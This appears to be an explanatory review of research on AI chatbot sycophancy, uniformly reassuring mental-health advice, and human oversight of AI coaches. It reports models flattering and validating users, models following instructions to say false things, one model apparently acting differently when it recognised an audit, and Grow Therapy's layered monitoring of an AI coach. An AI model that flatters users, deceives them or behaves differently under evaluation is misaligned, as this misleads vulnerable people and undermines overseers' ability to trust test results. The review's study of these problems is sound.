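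The study shows that sycophancy makes people want to use a chatbot more. This could lead to emotional dependence in some of them, but wanting to use a chatbot is very different from depending on it, and a single conversation can't reveal dependence. The study also did not measure whether anyone came back.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that comes closer to testing displacement. Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. The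 finding on satisfaction is the most troubling, because friends who disagree or are slow to reply may start to seem like hard work. However, lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that people see their friends less often.

Myra Cheng, who led the *Science* study, also worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, according to Stanford University (2026). To test that, researchers would have to follow people for much longer and watch how they deal with quarrels when no chatbot is available.

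### Compared with whom?

In July 2026 *Science* printed *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the study from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that agreeable replies made people less willing to make amends, and called sycophancy a predictable result of training on user preferences. But according to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), a Simanaitis Says blog post that quotes the exchange, Meng questioned the human comparison because strangers on Reddit may not represent real social life and people flatter each other too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic, and that the balance is hardest to get right for vulnerable people.

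In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single comparison is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict for comparison because users often see AI as impartial, and they got similar results when they used paid online raters instead of Reddit. They left open whether close friends would be more or less critical than strangers.

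Meng's point limits what we can conclude from the 49%. Models take the user's side more than strangers do, but perhaps no more than a loyal best friend would. Still, such a friend usually knows the user, may know the other person, and will be around if the advice goes wrong. Users also know that a friend is biased, whereas many assume a chatbot isn't. The objection doesn't affect the three experiments, because they compared two kinds of reply.

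*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides better evidence against the paper's wider conclusion. In its experiment, an ordinary language model used measurably sycophantic language, but its advice tended to improve people's judgement. Making the model more sycophantic weakened its tendency to bring people's decisions closer together, but did not push those decisions further apart on average. The same paper acknowledges that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

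These findings are compatible. A flattering reply can still contain useful information, which may matter more than the flattery when someone is choosing a pension. In a quarrel, the most useful information is often how the other person sees it, and sycophantic replies tend to leave that out.

### Sycophancy in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in practice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) searched a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

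It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12% of the conversations, so about a third of the sycophantic ones were about relationships (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09).

Anthropic attributes the high rate for relationships partly to users who push back. People objected to Claude's view in 21% of relationship conversations, versus an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But this explains very little of the gap, because a six-point increase in pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. One-sided stories, which Anthropic also mentions, or strong emotions probably matter more.

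Anthropic's 9% can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' figures. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements only among replies that took a side, often on questions where the user was clearly in the wrong, while Anthropic graded whole conversations of every kind. We also don't know how often Claude's agreement was harmful.

### What people regret later

An earlier Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looked for more serious cases. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of what it calls disempowerment, where a chatbot leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, adopt values that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm.

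Anthropic reports these rates for severe cases:

| What the grader looked for | Severe cases |
| --- | --- |
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | 1 in 300 |

Mild cases of each distortion were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The most common way Claude could distort someone's beliefs was sycophantic validation, such as replying "CONFIRMED" or "EXACTLY" to a speculative theory. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest overall potential for disempowerment, followed by those about society and culture and those about health. *Who's in Charge?* calculates that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

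Some users evidently sent Claude-drafted messages to partners, relatives or people they were attracted to, and several regretted it immediately. One wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition." The study doesn't give a rate of regret because most people never come back to report what happened.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They gave one less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or judgement. So people can rate the same sort of advice well when they read it and badly after they follow it, and a company that trains on the earlier ratings will reward advice that people later regret.

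Collecting ratings a week later would help but would still miss some cases, because people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to rate the conversations highly. Someone who breaks up with a faithful partner because a chatbot agreed that he was cheating may be grateful for the advice for years. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical.

### Training a model to disagree

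After finding a lot of sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic tried to train its next models to avoid it. It identified how people pushed back in conversations where Claude gave in, such as by criticising its first assessment or adding large amounts of one-sided detail. It then used these patterns to write artificial scenarios. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

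To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already written. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic chose the test conversations for being difficult, so the result doesn't show that the 25% rate in ordinary conversations has halved. The company acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't tell how much the new training contributed.

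Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade Claude's conversations, and staff checked only a small subset by hand. If Claude models tend to misclassify a certain kind of flattery as kindness, the grader could miss it in the original conversations, reward it in training and miss it again in the final test. Anthropic also has an interest in good results, though it published the unfavorable figures for relationships and spirituality. Outside researchers could check the results by having people, or another company's model, grade a sample of conversations that users agree to share.

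However, Anthropic's expert testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", and its sycophancy scores in an automated audit were very similar to those of earlier models, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). The audit may have shown less improvement because it covered more than relationship advice.

Newer models have had mixed results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, found them less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. They more often followed instructions to say something false when the harm seemed low. This is obedience to whoever sets up the chatbot rather than flattery of its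 user, but a company could exploit it to make an app more agreeable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, later that month, described its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

Such tests are also getting harder to trust. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, seemed to recognise that it was in a test, and to let this affect what it did, in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. A model that disagrees with users more readily when it recognises a test would look less sycophantic than it is. Tests based on real conversations, like the one for Opus 4.7, may be harder to recognise.

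Simple instructions can also help. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a chatbot endorsed delusions in 73.8% fewer replies when it was told not to simply agree. No real patients took part, so it is unknown how someone with delusions would react to replies that don't endorse them.

A model that criticised everyone would get a perfect score on a test that measured only sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes another way to retrain models, therefore also reports how often the models criticise people who did nothing wrong. Unfair criticism could do more harm than flattery to someone with depression who already blames herself for everything.

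### Whether people in distress need validation first

Some people would defend the validating reply to the woman who had the panic attack. Someone who is frightened or ashamed may stop listening, or close the app, if the reply opens with a challenge. Therapists usually try to show that they have understood a person before they question anything. A person who feels judged by a chatbot may also be less willing to ask a human for help afterward.

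This is a good argument for acknowledging feelings, but a weaker one for endorsing actions. Cheng and colleagues measured whether replies endorsed what people did, and found that a warm tone alone didn't distort people's judgement. A chatbot can therefore probably be kind without telling users they are right. In the Manchester and Durham experiments, validating phrases didn't make messages more comforting. But a person in despair may need much more acknowledgement than someone with an everyday upset before a suggestion is any use.

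Agreeing with users doesn't always comfort them. If someone with depression writes that their family would be better off without them, a model that agrees is being dangerously sycophantic, and it would be kinder to disagree.

None of the sycophancy experiments described here tested people in acute distress. Cheng and colleagues recruited from the general public and chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, which is plausible, but their results can't show whether people with psychosis or severe depression are affected more. The Anthropic data include vulnerable users, and the potential for disempowerment rose with how vulnerable they were. But the same grader judged vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same conversations, and people in crisis may bring up riskier subjects.

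A trial could settle part of this by giving people with moderate depression one of three kinds of reply to a real problem: validation only, validation followed by an honest challenge, or the challenge alone. The researchers would need to record who left the conversation early and what the others did about the problem over the next few weeks. They should also check how the chatbot responds when someone objects to the challenge, because Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where users pushed back.

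## Advice that is the same for everyone

A chatbot that sides with most of its users also tends to give them similar answers. Advice is homogenised when it varies less between people and situations than their needs do. Models reassure people in situations where human advisers would often be blunt, and they mostly suggest the same few therapies. Some of this sameness is good, but it could also spread one mistake to many people or narrow how they cope. The evidence for narrower coping is mostly indirect and comes from research on creativity and opinions.

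Advice can be the same in three ways:

- **Content:** a chatbot suggests the same remedies to different people, such as breathing exercises for a bad boss, a bereavement and a panic attack.
- **Approach:** a chatbot always takes the same stance, such as reassurance, even when the remedies differ.
- **Across models:** ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give similar answers, so asking a second chatbot adds little.

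Giving everyone the same advice works well when they have the same need and one treatment helps most of them. Nearly everyone with chronic insomnia should hear about cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, and a chatbot that gave each of them a different remedy just for variety would do worse. But the same advice does harm when it ignores a difference that matters. For example, part of this therapy involves cutting the time a person spends in bed, which can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder.

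### Reassurance as the default

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, took 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit forums on subjects such as depression, domestic violence, infidelity and money. They compared the top-rated human reply to each with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge scored how comforting or challenging each reply was, and how well it helped the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision. Those two scores placed every reply in one of five groups:

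- reassuring, which supports the person and respects their judgement
- constructively challenging, which tells them something hard to hear but useful
- practical, which gives neutral instructions
- enabling, which comforts them but accepts doubtful claims or takes the decision away from them
- cynical, which is harsh and offers no way forward.

The judge labelled 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies as reassuring, compared with 46.2% of the human ones.

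To summarise this variety in one number, the researchers calculated the effective number of approaches, which is the exponential of a quantity called entropy:

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

The score is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of replies that take each approach. It ranges from 1, for an adviser who uses only one approach, to 5, for one who uses all five equally. An adviser who reassures people 95% of the time and challenges them 5% of the time has an entropy of −(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.199 and a score of exp(0.199) ≈ 1.2. The score is close to 1 because the adviser rarely uses the second approach. Human replies scored 3.87, while the models scored between 1.01 and 1.45.

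A high score isn't necessarily good, because bad advice also counts as variety. An adviser who picked an approach at random would score 5. About 41% of the human replies were enabling or cynical. If we leave out those two categories and recalculate from the published shares, the human score falls to about 1.9 and the models score between 1.0 and 1.2. The models' advice still varies less, but much of the original gap came from enabling and cynical replies, which few people would want more of.

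Whether the approach changes with the situation matters more. The share of human replies that were not reassuring ranged from 26% on the domestic violence forum to 93% on posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. GPT-5.1's share never rose above 1.1%. Gemini 3 Pro's varied more, reaching 26% on the posts where the writer had been judged in the wrong.

These percentages depend heavily on which model is the judge. The researchers repeated the labelling with two other models. The table shows the share of replies that each judge labelled reassuring, with the effective number of approaches in brackets.

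| Judge | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano (main judge) | 46.2% (3.87) | 99.8% (1.01) | 95.5% (1.24) | 91.3% (1.45) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% (4.65) | 78.8% (2.10) | 63.4% (2.82) | 55.4% (3.10) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.5% (4.37) | 92.0% (1.42) | 75.3% (2.34) | 65.4% (2.78) |

In all three judges' ratings, models reassured more and varied less than people, but only the main judge's ratings showed almost no variation. The main judge's scores for realism and respect for the person's judgement exactly matched one researcher's labels only 47% of the time. The replies counted as reassuring also include some with a neutral tone. These results therefore support the conclusion that the models lean strongly towards reassurance, but not that they only reassure.

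Reassurance seems to come largely from the later stages of training, some of which reward replies that people like. Kumar and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3, a small open model whose developers published versions from each stage. The reassuring share rose from 26.9% before the later stages to 74.0% after them.

### Why copying human replies failed

To make a model's advice more varied, Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on human advice in three ways. Its effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, at least as high as the human score for the same situations. But the retrained models learned the harshness of human advice better than its usefulness. In situations where the human reply had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the models' replies were cynical.

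The researchers then asked 178 people experienced in giving advice to rank replies without knowing their source. These raters placed each retrained model above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want now and for what would help in the longer term. They also rated the retrained models' replies as more harmful, by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 7. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which experienced advisers preferred AI replies to the best Reddit replies.

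A better method used human replies to decide the approach but let the model write its own words:

1. The model wrote several replies to each situation, half of them with a hint about why the human adviser might have answered as they did.
2. The researchers trained the model on the reply whose approach was closest to the human one.
3. The model then practised on new replies, and another AI model rewarded those with a suitable tone, a good understanding of the situation, honesty, little risk of harm and no padding.

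After this training, the model constructively challenged people in 51% of the situations that called for it, compared with about 16% for the original model in a related test. It also challenged people in 6.4% of the situations that didn't call for it. A new group of 159 raters ranked the trained model above the original 56% of the time for longer-term help and about half the time for immediate appeal.

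But raters also thought its advice slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on the seven-point scale. The AI judges had predicted less harm, so a company that relied on them would have missed the problem. The raters were judging other people's situations, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice. For someone who is already ashamed or suicidal, the harm from a little more unnecessary criticism could outweigh a modest gain in usefulness.

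The original model may have had some of the information it needed. The researchers could identify 75% of the situations that called for a challenge from the model's internal numbers before it wrote anything, but its replies gave a constructive challenge in only 5% of such situations. A much simpler analysis of the text worked nearly as well overall, so the model may contain this information without using it.

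### When someone describes abuse

Models can also recognise that a relationship is harmful without advising the person to leave, as van Nuenen found in *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026). The study compared the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum, with advice from four cheap, widely used models. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the commenters did. The table shows how strongly the wording of the comments and of the models' advice leaned towards leaving, on a scale from 0 to 1.

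| Posts | Top human comments | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 891 that all four models classified as harmful | 0.64 | 0.39 on average |
| 153 where at least 70% of comments used language about leaving | 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.57 |

The 891 posts are the most informative because the models had classified them as harmful. The models' average score on them was still not far above the 0.28 they reached on posts where none of them identified harm. The gap on the 153 posts is larger partly because van Nuenen selected posts where people wrote about leaving, which makes the human score high.

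In one post, a woman described a partner who tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top comment began, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model's reply included a question about whether she had tried talking openly about how his behaviour made her feel. Doing so could be dangerous, since a controlling partner may punish her for raising it. GPT-4.1-nano's replies included advice to consider the partner's point of view about 10 times as often as human comments did, and Ministral 8B's did so about 32 times as often. This is compatible with the evidence that models take the user's side, because a reply can validate someone's feelings without taking a firm position on the partner.

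Reddit is a poor standard for advice, as van Nuenen stresses. Its users upvote advice that sounds certain, and advice to leave at once assumes that the person has money and somewhere to go. A violent partner can also be most dangerous when the person leaves. The best reply would probably call the behaviour abuse, ask whether the person is safe and suggest a specialist service that can help them plan.

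DeepSeek v3.2 leaned towards advising people to leave nearly twice as strongly as GPT-4.1-nano, and it told one woman to "RUN". When van Nuenen told the models to answer like a commenter on the forum, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. So the caution is partly a default that developers could change for clear cases of abuse.

### The same treatments for the same case

AI models give the most similar advice about established treatments. In their audit of 41 models, Flathers and colleagues collected 35,055 replies to 19 case descriptions, 17 of which described a disorder. In the typical disorder case, the most common therapy appeared in 84% of replies to open questions and questions about therapy. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions, appeared in 98.5% of replies about borderline personality disorder, and 92.5% of replies about generalised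 anxiety recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. Advice varied more for medication, where the top choice typically appeared in 60% of replies, and for apps, where it appeared in 44%.

This sameness is mostly good, because the leading therapies are well established, and the replies often mentioned alternatives too. But the researchers gave every model the same cases, so the audit can't show whether the advice changes enough from person to person. They could test this by describing two people with equally severe depression, one with a newborn and one who works nights, and checking whether the suggestions differ in sensible ways.

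The sameness in app recommendations is less welcome. When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two popular meditation apps, in all 19 cases. One or the other came first in seven cases, mostly where no app existed for the specific problem. For someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, 84% of replies about apps recommended Calm. This probably does little harm, but it gives two well-known companies an advantage that has little to do with what the person needs.

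### Different advice for the wrong reasons

Advice can also change with details that shouldn't matter much. Flathers and colleagues wrote three versions of each case, as if a clinician, a caregiver or the patient were asking. One case described binge-eating disorder, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved only one drug, the stimulant lisdexamfetamine.

| Who asked | Replies that raised the drug unprompted | Replies that recommended it when asked about medication |
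| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Caregiver | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

Patients could usually get the information, but only if they asked about medication, and someone who has never heard that a drug can help with binge eating might not think to ask. But the drug is risky for people with certain other disorders, which is some reason for models to be slower to suggest it to a person who describes only their own symptoms.

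The comparison also varied both who was asking and whether the diagnosis was named. The clinician versions named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that described a disorder, but most of the caregiver and patient versions described only symptoms. The models may have been responding to the missing diagnosis rather than to who was asking. A fairer test would state the same diagnosis in the same words in the clinician and patient versions.

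Advice on quitting smoking can be judged against a clearer standard, because medical bodies have published guidance on what works. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting on behalf of 12 invented users and collected 2,880 replies. The users were aged 16, 21, 40 or 68 and claimed different levels of expertise.

Every model mentioned prescription drugs for quitting smoking less often to the 16-year-olds than to older users. GPT-5.5 did so in 22% of replies to teenagers and 88% of replies to the 40-year-olds. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet gave experts an average of 2.7 of the researchers' seven basic facts and novices 4.2. Telling a chatbot more about yourself could therefore get you a less complete answer. A pharmacist who has smoked for decades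 may still need to hear about a helpline. But the invented users also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

The researchers then tested a short instruction to give every user the same core facts whenever they are relevant, which they call a factual floor. The models could still adapt their tone and vocabulary. The instruction cut the gap between age groups in mentions of prescription drugs to 10 percentage points or less in every model. But it also made Grok 4.3 write much shorter replies, and the share of its replies that mentioned the health risks of smoking fell from 83% to 63%.

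Yousefi and colleagues point out that giving teenagers the same advice as everyone else isn't clearly right either. The FDA has not approved these drugs for adolescents, and the evidence on whether they help is limited. A good reply to a 16-year-old could name the drugs and explain why doctors don't usually start with them at that age. The scoring software checked only whether a reply named a drug, so it counted recommendations and warnings the same way.

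A minimum like this might suit mental health advice. For example, an AI could tell everyone who mentions stopping an antidepressant that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, whether they sound like a nurse or a frightened teenager. It could then adapt the rest of its reply to the person.

### Suggestions to do more

When people and chatbots give mental health advice, they usually suggest adding something to one's life. *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems* (Barry and Adelina, 2025) reports eight studies of additive advice, such as taking up yoga, and subtractive advice, such as giving up gambling. In the first, 240 Americans read about people with depression or anxiety and offered an average of 2.8 additive suggestions and 0.9 subtractive ones per case. In 121 Reddit replies about anxiety and depression, the averages were 1.9 additive suggestions and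 0.2 subtractive ones.

GPT-4o also gave more additive than subtractive advice in 800 replies to invented cases, even when the person's only problems were things they could stop doing, such as gambling. People given similar cases offered about equal amounts of each. But the researchers had taught those people the difference between the two kinds and given them boxes for subtractive suggestions, whereas GPT-4o got an open question. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compared people with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, cites earlier evidence that people subtract more often when the instructions mention subtraction as an option.

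People may favour advice to add something because they associate "more" with "better". They may also know too little about a stranger's life to say what the person should remove. When participants advised a close friend, they offered similar amounts of additive and subtractive advice and ranked the subtractive advice as more helpful. A chatbot often has as little information about a user as a stranger would, but it can prompt the user for more. Adelina suggests in the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) that chatbots prompt people to explore what they could remove from their lives.

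The extra tasks could overwhelm someone who is already exhausted. A woman with burnout who is advised to journal, exercise, meditate and plan her meals has four more tasks she could fail at, and she might do better to drop an evening commitment. But Barry and Adelina did not test whether advice to add tasks overwhelms people, or whether it works better than advice to drop them. For a depressed person who has stopped doing almost everything, adding one small activity is often good advice.

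### Language and culture

Advice that suits one culture may fit badly in another. For example, telling an adult to move out of their parents' home might sound sensible in London but cruel in a family where several generations depend on each other.

*Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) examined 625 real mental health cases from Bangladesh. Clinical psychologists answered some of them in Bangla, and three models answered the rest. Cultural appropriateness was the models' weakest area. They averaged between 3.6 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the psychologists averaged 4.6. The gaps were widest in sensitive cases such as sexual abuse and self-harm.

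The comparison is rough, because the psychologists and the models answered different cases and another AI model, Grok 4, did the scoring. The psychologists also scored lowest on culture, so Grok may simply have marked it more strictly. But the models had detailed instructions and examples from psychologists, which ordinary users would not provide, so an ordinary chatbot might do worse.

A developer could try to solve this by telling a model to answer as a native speaker of Korean, for example. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested such instructions with 600 questions about relationships, family, friends and work. Eight models answered the questions in English, in English while posing as native speakers of 12 other languages, and in those 12 languages. When the models had to choose one course of action, they chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in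 English without a persona, 32.3% when posing as native speakers and 28.8% when answering in the other languages.

A model posing as a Korean speaker gave different advice from one working in Korean, and its choices were closer to those made in English. It also gave less practical help with planning what to say and anticipating the reaction. The differences in recommended action were fairly small, though, and the researchers didn't ask native speakers which advice they preferred. The questions all came from an English-language forum, so they may leave out problems that matter more elsewhere.

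There are also signs that AI advice defaults to American information. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 19.9% of replies cited the FDA and fewer than 0.1% cited any other country's regulator. The researchers used US accounts and American English, so this was partly to be expected. Someone in Kenya or Bangladesh who asks in English might still be told about medicines and services they can't get.

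### The risk of one shared adviser

The concern about sameness goes beyond any single reply. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that people once went to many different advisers and now consult a handful of models. It warns that they could lose originality and take on a model's moral commitments without choosing them. For people in distress, the argument has six steps, and the evidence for them varies:

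1. **Many people ask a few models.** The earlier surveys and company figures support this.
2. **A model gives different people similar advice.** Researchers have measured this for approach and, in test cases, for content. The audits also show that advice varies with the asker, though sometimes for poor reasons.
3. **Different models have the same faults.** This is only partly measured. The models in these studies share a reassuring manner and favour the same therapies, but they differ in how readily they advise someone to leave a partner. Agreement on good treatments doesn't show that they make the same mistakes.
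4. **People act on the advice.** Most participants in the UK trial said they had, but nobody checked.
5. **One flaw can therefore harm many people at once.** This follows if the earlier steps hold, but researchers have not measured how often it happens.
6. **Over time, people cope in fewer ways.** This is mostly an inference from research on creativity and opinions.

Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to happen together. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an adviser who is wrong 1% of the time. If each has a separate adviser, about 10 people will get bad advice. If they share one adviser that tells everyone the same thing, usually nobody gets bad advice, but 1% of the time all 1,000 do. Sharing an adviser doesn't by itself change the average number of people who get bad advice, which is 10 in both cases.

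It does make second opinions less useful. Suppose a person asks three advisers, each wrong 10% of the time, and goes with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three advisers each have a 10% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is 2.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 10%. This can happen even when some of the advisers are people. A friend who put the same question to ChatGPT before answering doesn't add much of a second opinion.

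An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more sycophantic for a great many users within days. Because they all used the same model, OpenAI could also correct the fault for all of them by withdrawing the update, which would be impossible with thousands of separate human advisers. But OpenAI had to notice the fault first, and slightly poor advice to people with bipolar disorder could go unnoticed for much longer.

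The claim that people will cope in fewer ways has the weakest support. The LessWrong essay cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. In another study, people who wrote with a biased AI assistant later expressed opinions closer to that bias. Neither study examined how people cope with personal difficulties such as a divorce.

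In a closer test, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026, *Deflecting the Value Compass*) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend a decision. Each chatbot gave different people very similar replies.

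After talking to a chatbot, people put more weight on personal goals such as achievement than those who had only read the text (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51). All three chatbots shifted people's values in much the same direction. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, and Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's written advice had become more alike.

This is mildly reassuring, because people can use very similar chatbots and still reach their own conclusions. But each conversation lasted at most ten minutes, and someone who has asked the same chatbot about every problem for two years might be affected quite differently. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group also read AI-written text, so the experiment didn't measure how AI changes the variety of advice compared with no AI.

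Even if people cope in fewer ways, they won't necessarily be worse off. If everyone who drinks to get to sleep switched to a therapy that works, their coping would be less varied, but their health would be better. The people most at risk are those for whom the standard advice fails and who might otherwise have heard of an alternative from a relative, a priest or a stranger on a forum. A chatbot could help them by asking whether its first suggestion worked and offering something different if it didn't.

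## Human oversight and what the law requires

A chatbot can ask whether its first suggestion worked, but a person who is getting worse may not reply, or may not realise they are getting worse. Safe support therefore depends on somebody else noticing when the advice fails. Research on attention gives good reasons to doubt the common assumption among professionals and lawmakers that it is safest for a clinician to approve everything an AI system writes. However, there seems to be no trial that compares the main forms of oversight in mental health care. Several US states now ban AI therapy, but the bans mostly affect products offered as therapy, not the general-purpose chatbots most people use.

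### Ways to oversee an AI adviser

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person reviews each AI output before it takes effect. In human-on-the-loop oversight, people monitor the system as a whole and step in on flagged or sampled cases. Services can combine several of the arrangements below.

| Form of oversight | How it works | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts shape the system beforehand | Clinicians write its instructions, set limits and test it on invented cases | Known mistakes, such as diet tips for someone with an eating disorder | Problems nobody thought to test, and later changes to the software |
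| A person reviews every reply | A clinician approves or rewrites each reply before the user sees it | A plainly harmful reply | Rare mistakes among hundreds of good replies |
| Monitoring with escalation | Software checks messages during the conversation and alerts people to danger | Suicidal thoughts that the user mentions | A crisis that the user hides |
| Later audit | Reviewers read a sample of past conversations | Faults that recur, such as sycophancy | Rare failures outside the sample |
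| The user's therapist sees the conversations | A clinician who knows the person can read what they and the AI wrote | Advice that is wrong for this person | Anything in conversations the therapist doesn't open |

Dependence that grows slowly is hard to catch with most of these methods. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every night for three months and gradually stops calling her sister. Each of the 90 conversations could be kind and sensible, so a clinician who reviewed the replies one by one would approve them all. She never mentions suicide, so the monitoring software flags nothing. Auditors who read a random 2% of conversations would see about two of hers, and a different auditor would probably read each one.

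A therapist who could see all 90, or software that counted how often and how late each person used the service, might notice the pattern. But frequent use doesn't prove dependence, so someone would still have to ask her how she copes when the chatbot is down.

Noshin and Sultana quote a Reddit user whose partner constantly asked ChatGPT for reassurance, even about whether he was making smart choices with food. When his therapist told him to stop, he became very angry and planned to cancel his next appointment. This is one person's account of someone else's therapy, but it suggests that even a therapist who notices dependence on a chatbot has to raise it carefully.

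Audits have a further weakness with rare failures. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong and reviewers read 500 at random, their chance of seeing even one such conversation is:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

Reviewers would probably find no problems and conclude that all was well. They do better if something directs them to the conversations most likely to have gone wrong.

### An AI coach between therapy sessions

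Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, lets its clients talk to an AI coach between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 of these conversations over about ten months. The paper calls the arrangement human-on-the-loop oversight and divides it into three layers.

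The first layer is preventive design. Licensed psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which draw on cognitive behavioural therapy and other established methods. The coach helps clients reflect and practise skills. It sends them back to their therapist for a diagnosis, a change of treatment, questions about medication or work on trauma. Before releasing a new version, the team tests it in long simulated conversations, because danger may emerge only gradually. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and slowly reveals that they have been taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. Another language model scores the coach's responses, and the team checks a sample of these scores against human ratings.

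The second layer works during the conversation. While one model writes the coach's reply, a separate safety model examines the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. What happens next depends on how serious the concern is:

- If there is none, the client receives the coach's reply.
- If it is mild, the system checks how the client is and suggests support. Someone who describes fights with a partner might get a question about whether they feel safe at home.
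- If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the number of a national crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off for any or all of them.

In the third layer, a language model scores every finished conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They prioritize conversations with a safety alert and read a larger share of conversations that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of the rest, which can reveal problems the software missed.

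Using a separate safety model is sensible, because a coach that has drifted into agreeing with a client may be a poor judge of whether the client is in danger. But if the conversation is paused, someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts loses the coach at that moment, and a therapist may not see the alert until morning. Scult and colleagues do not report how quickly therapists responded or how the clients fared.

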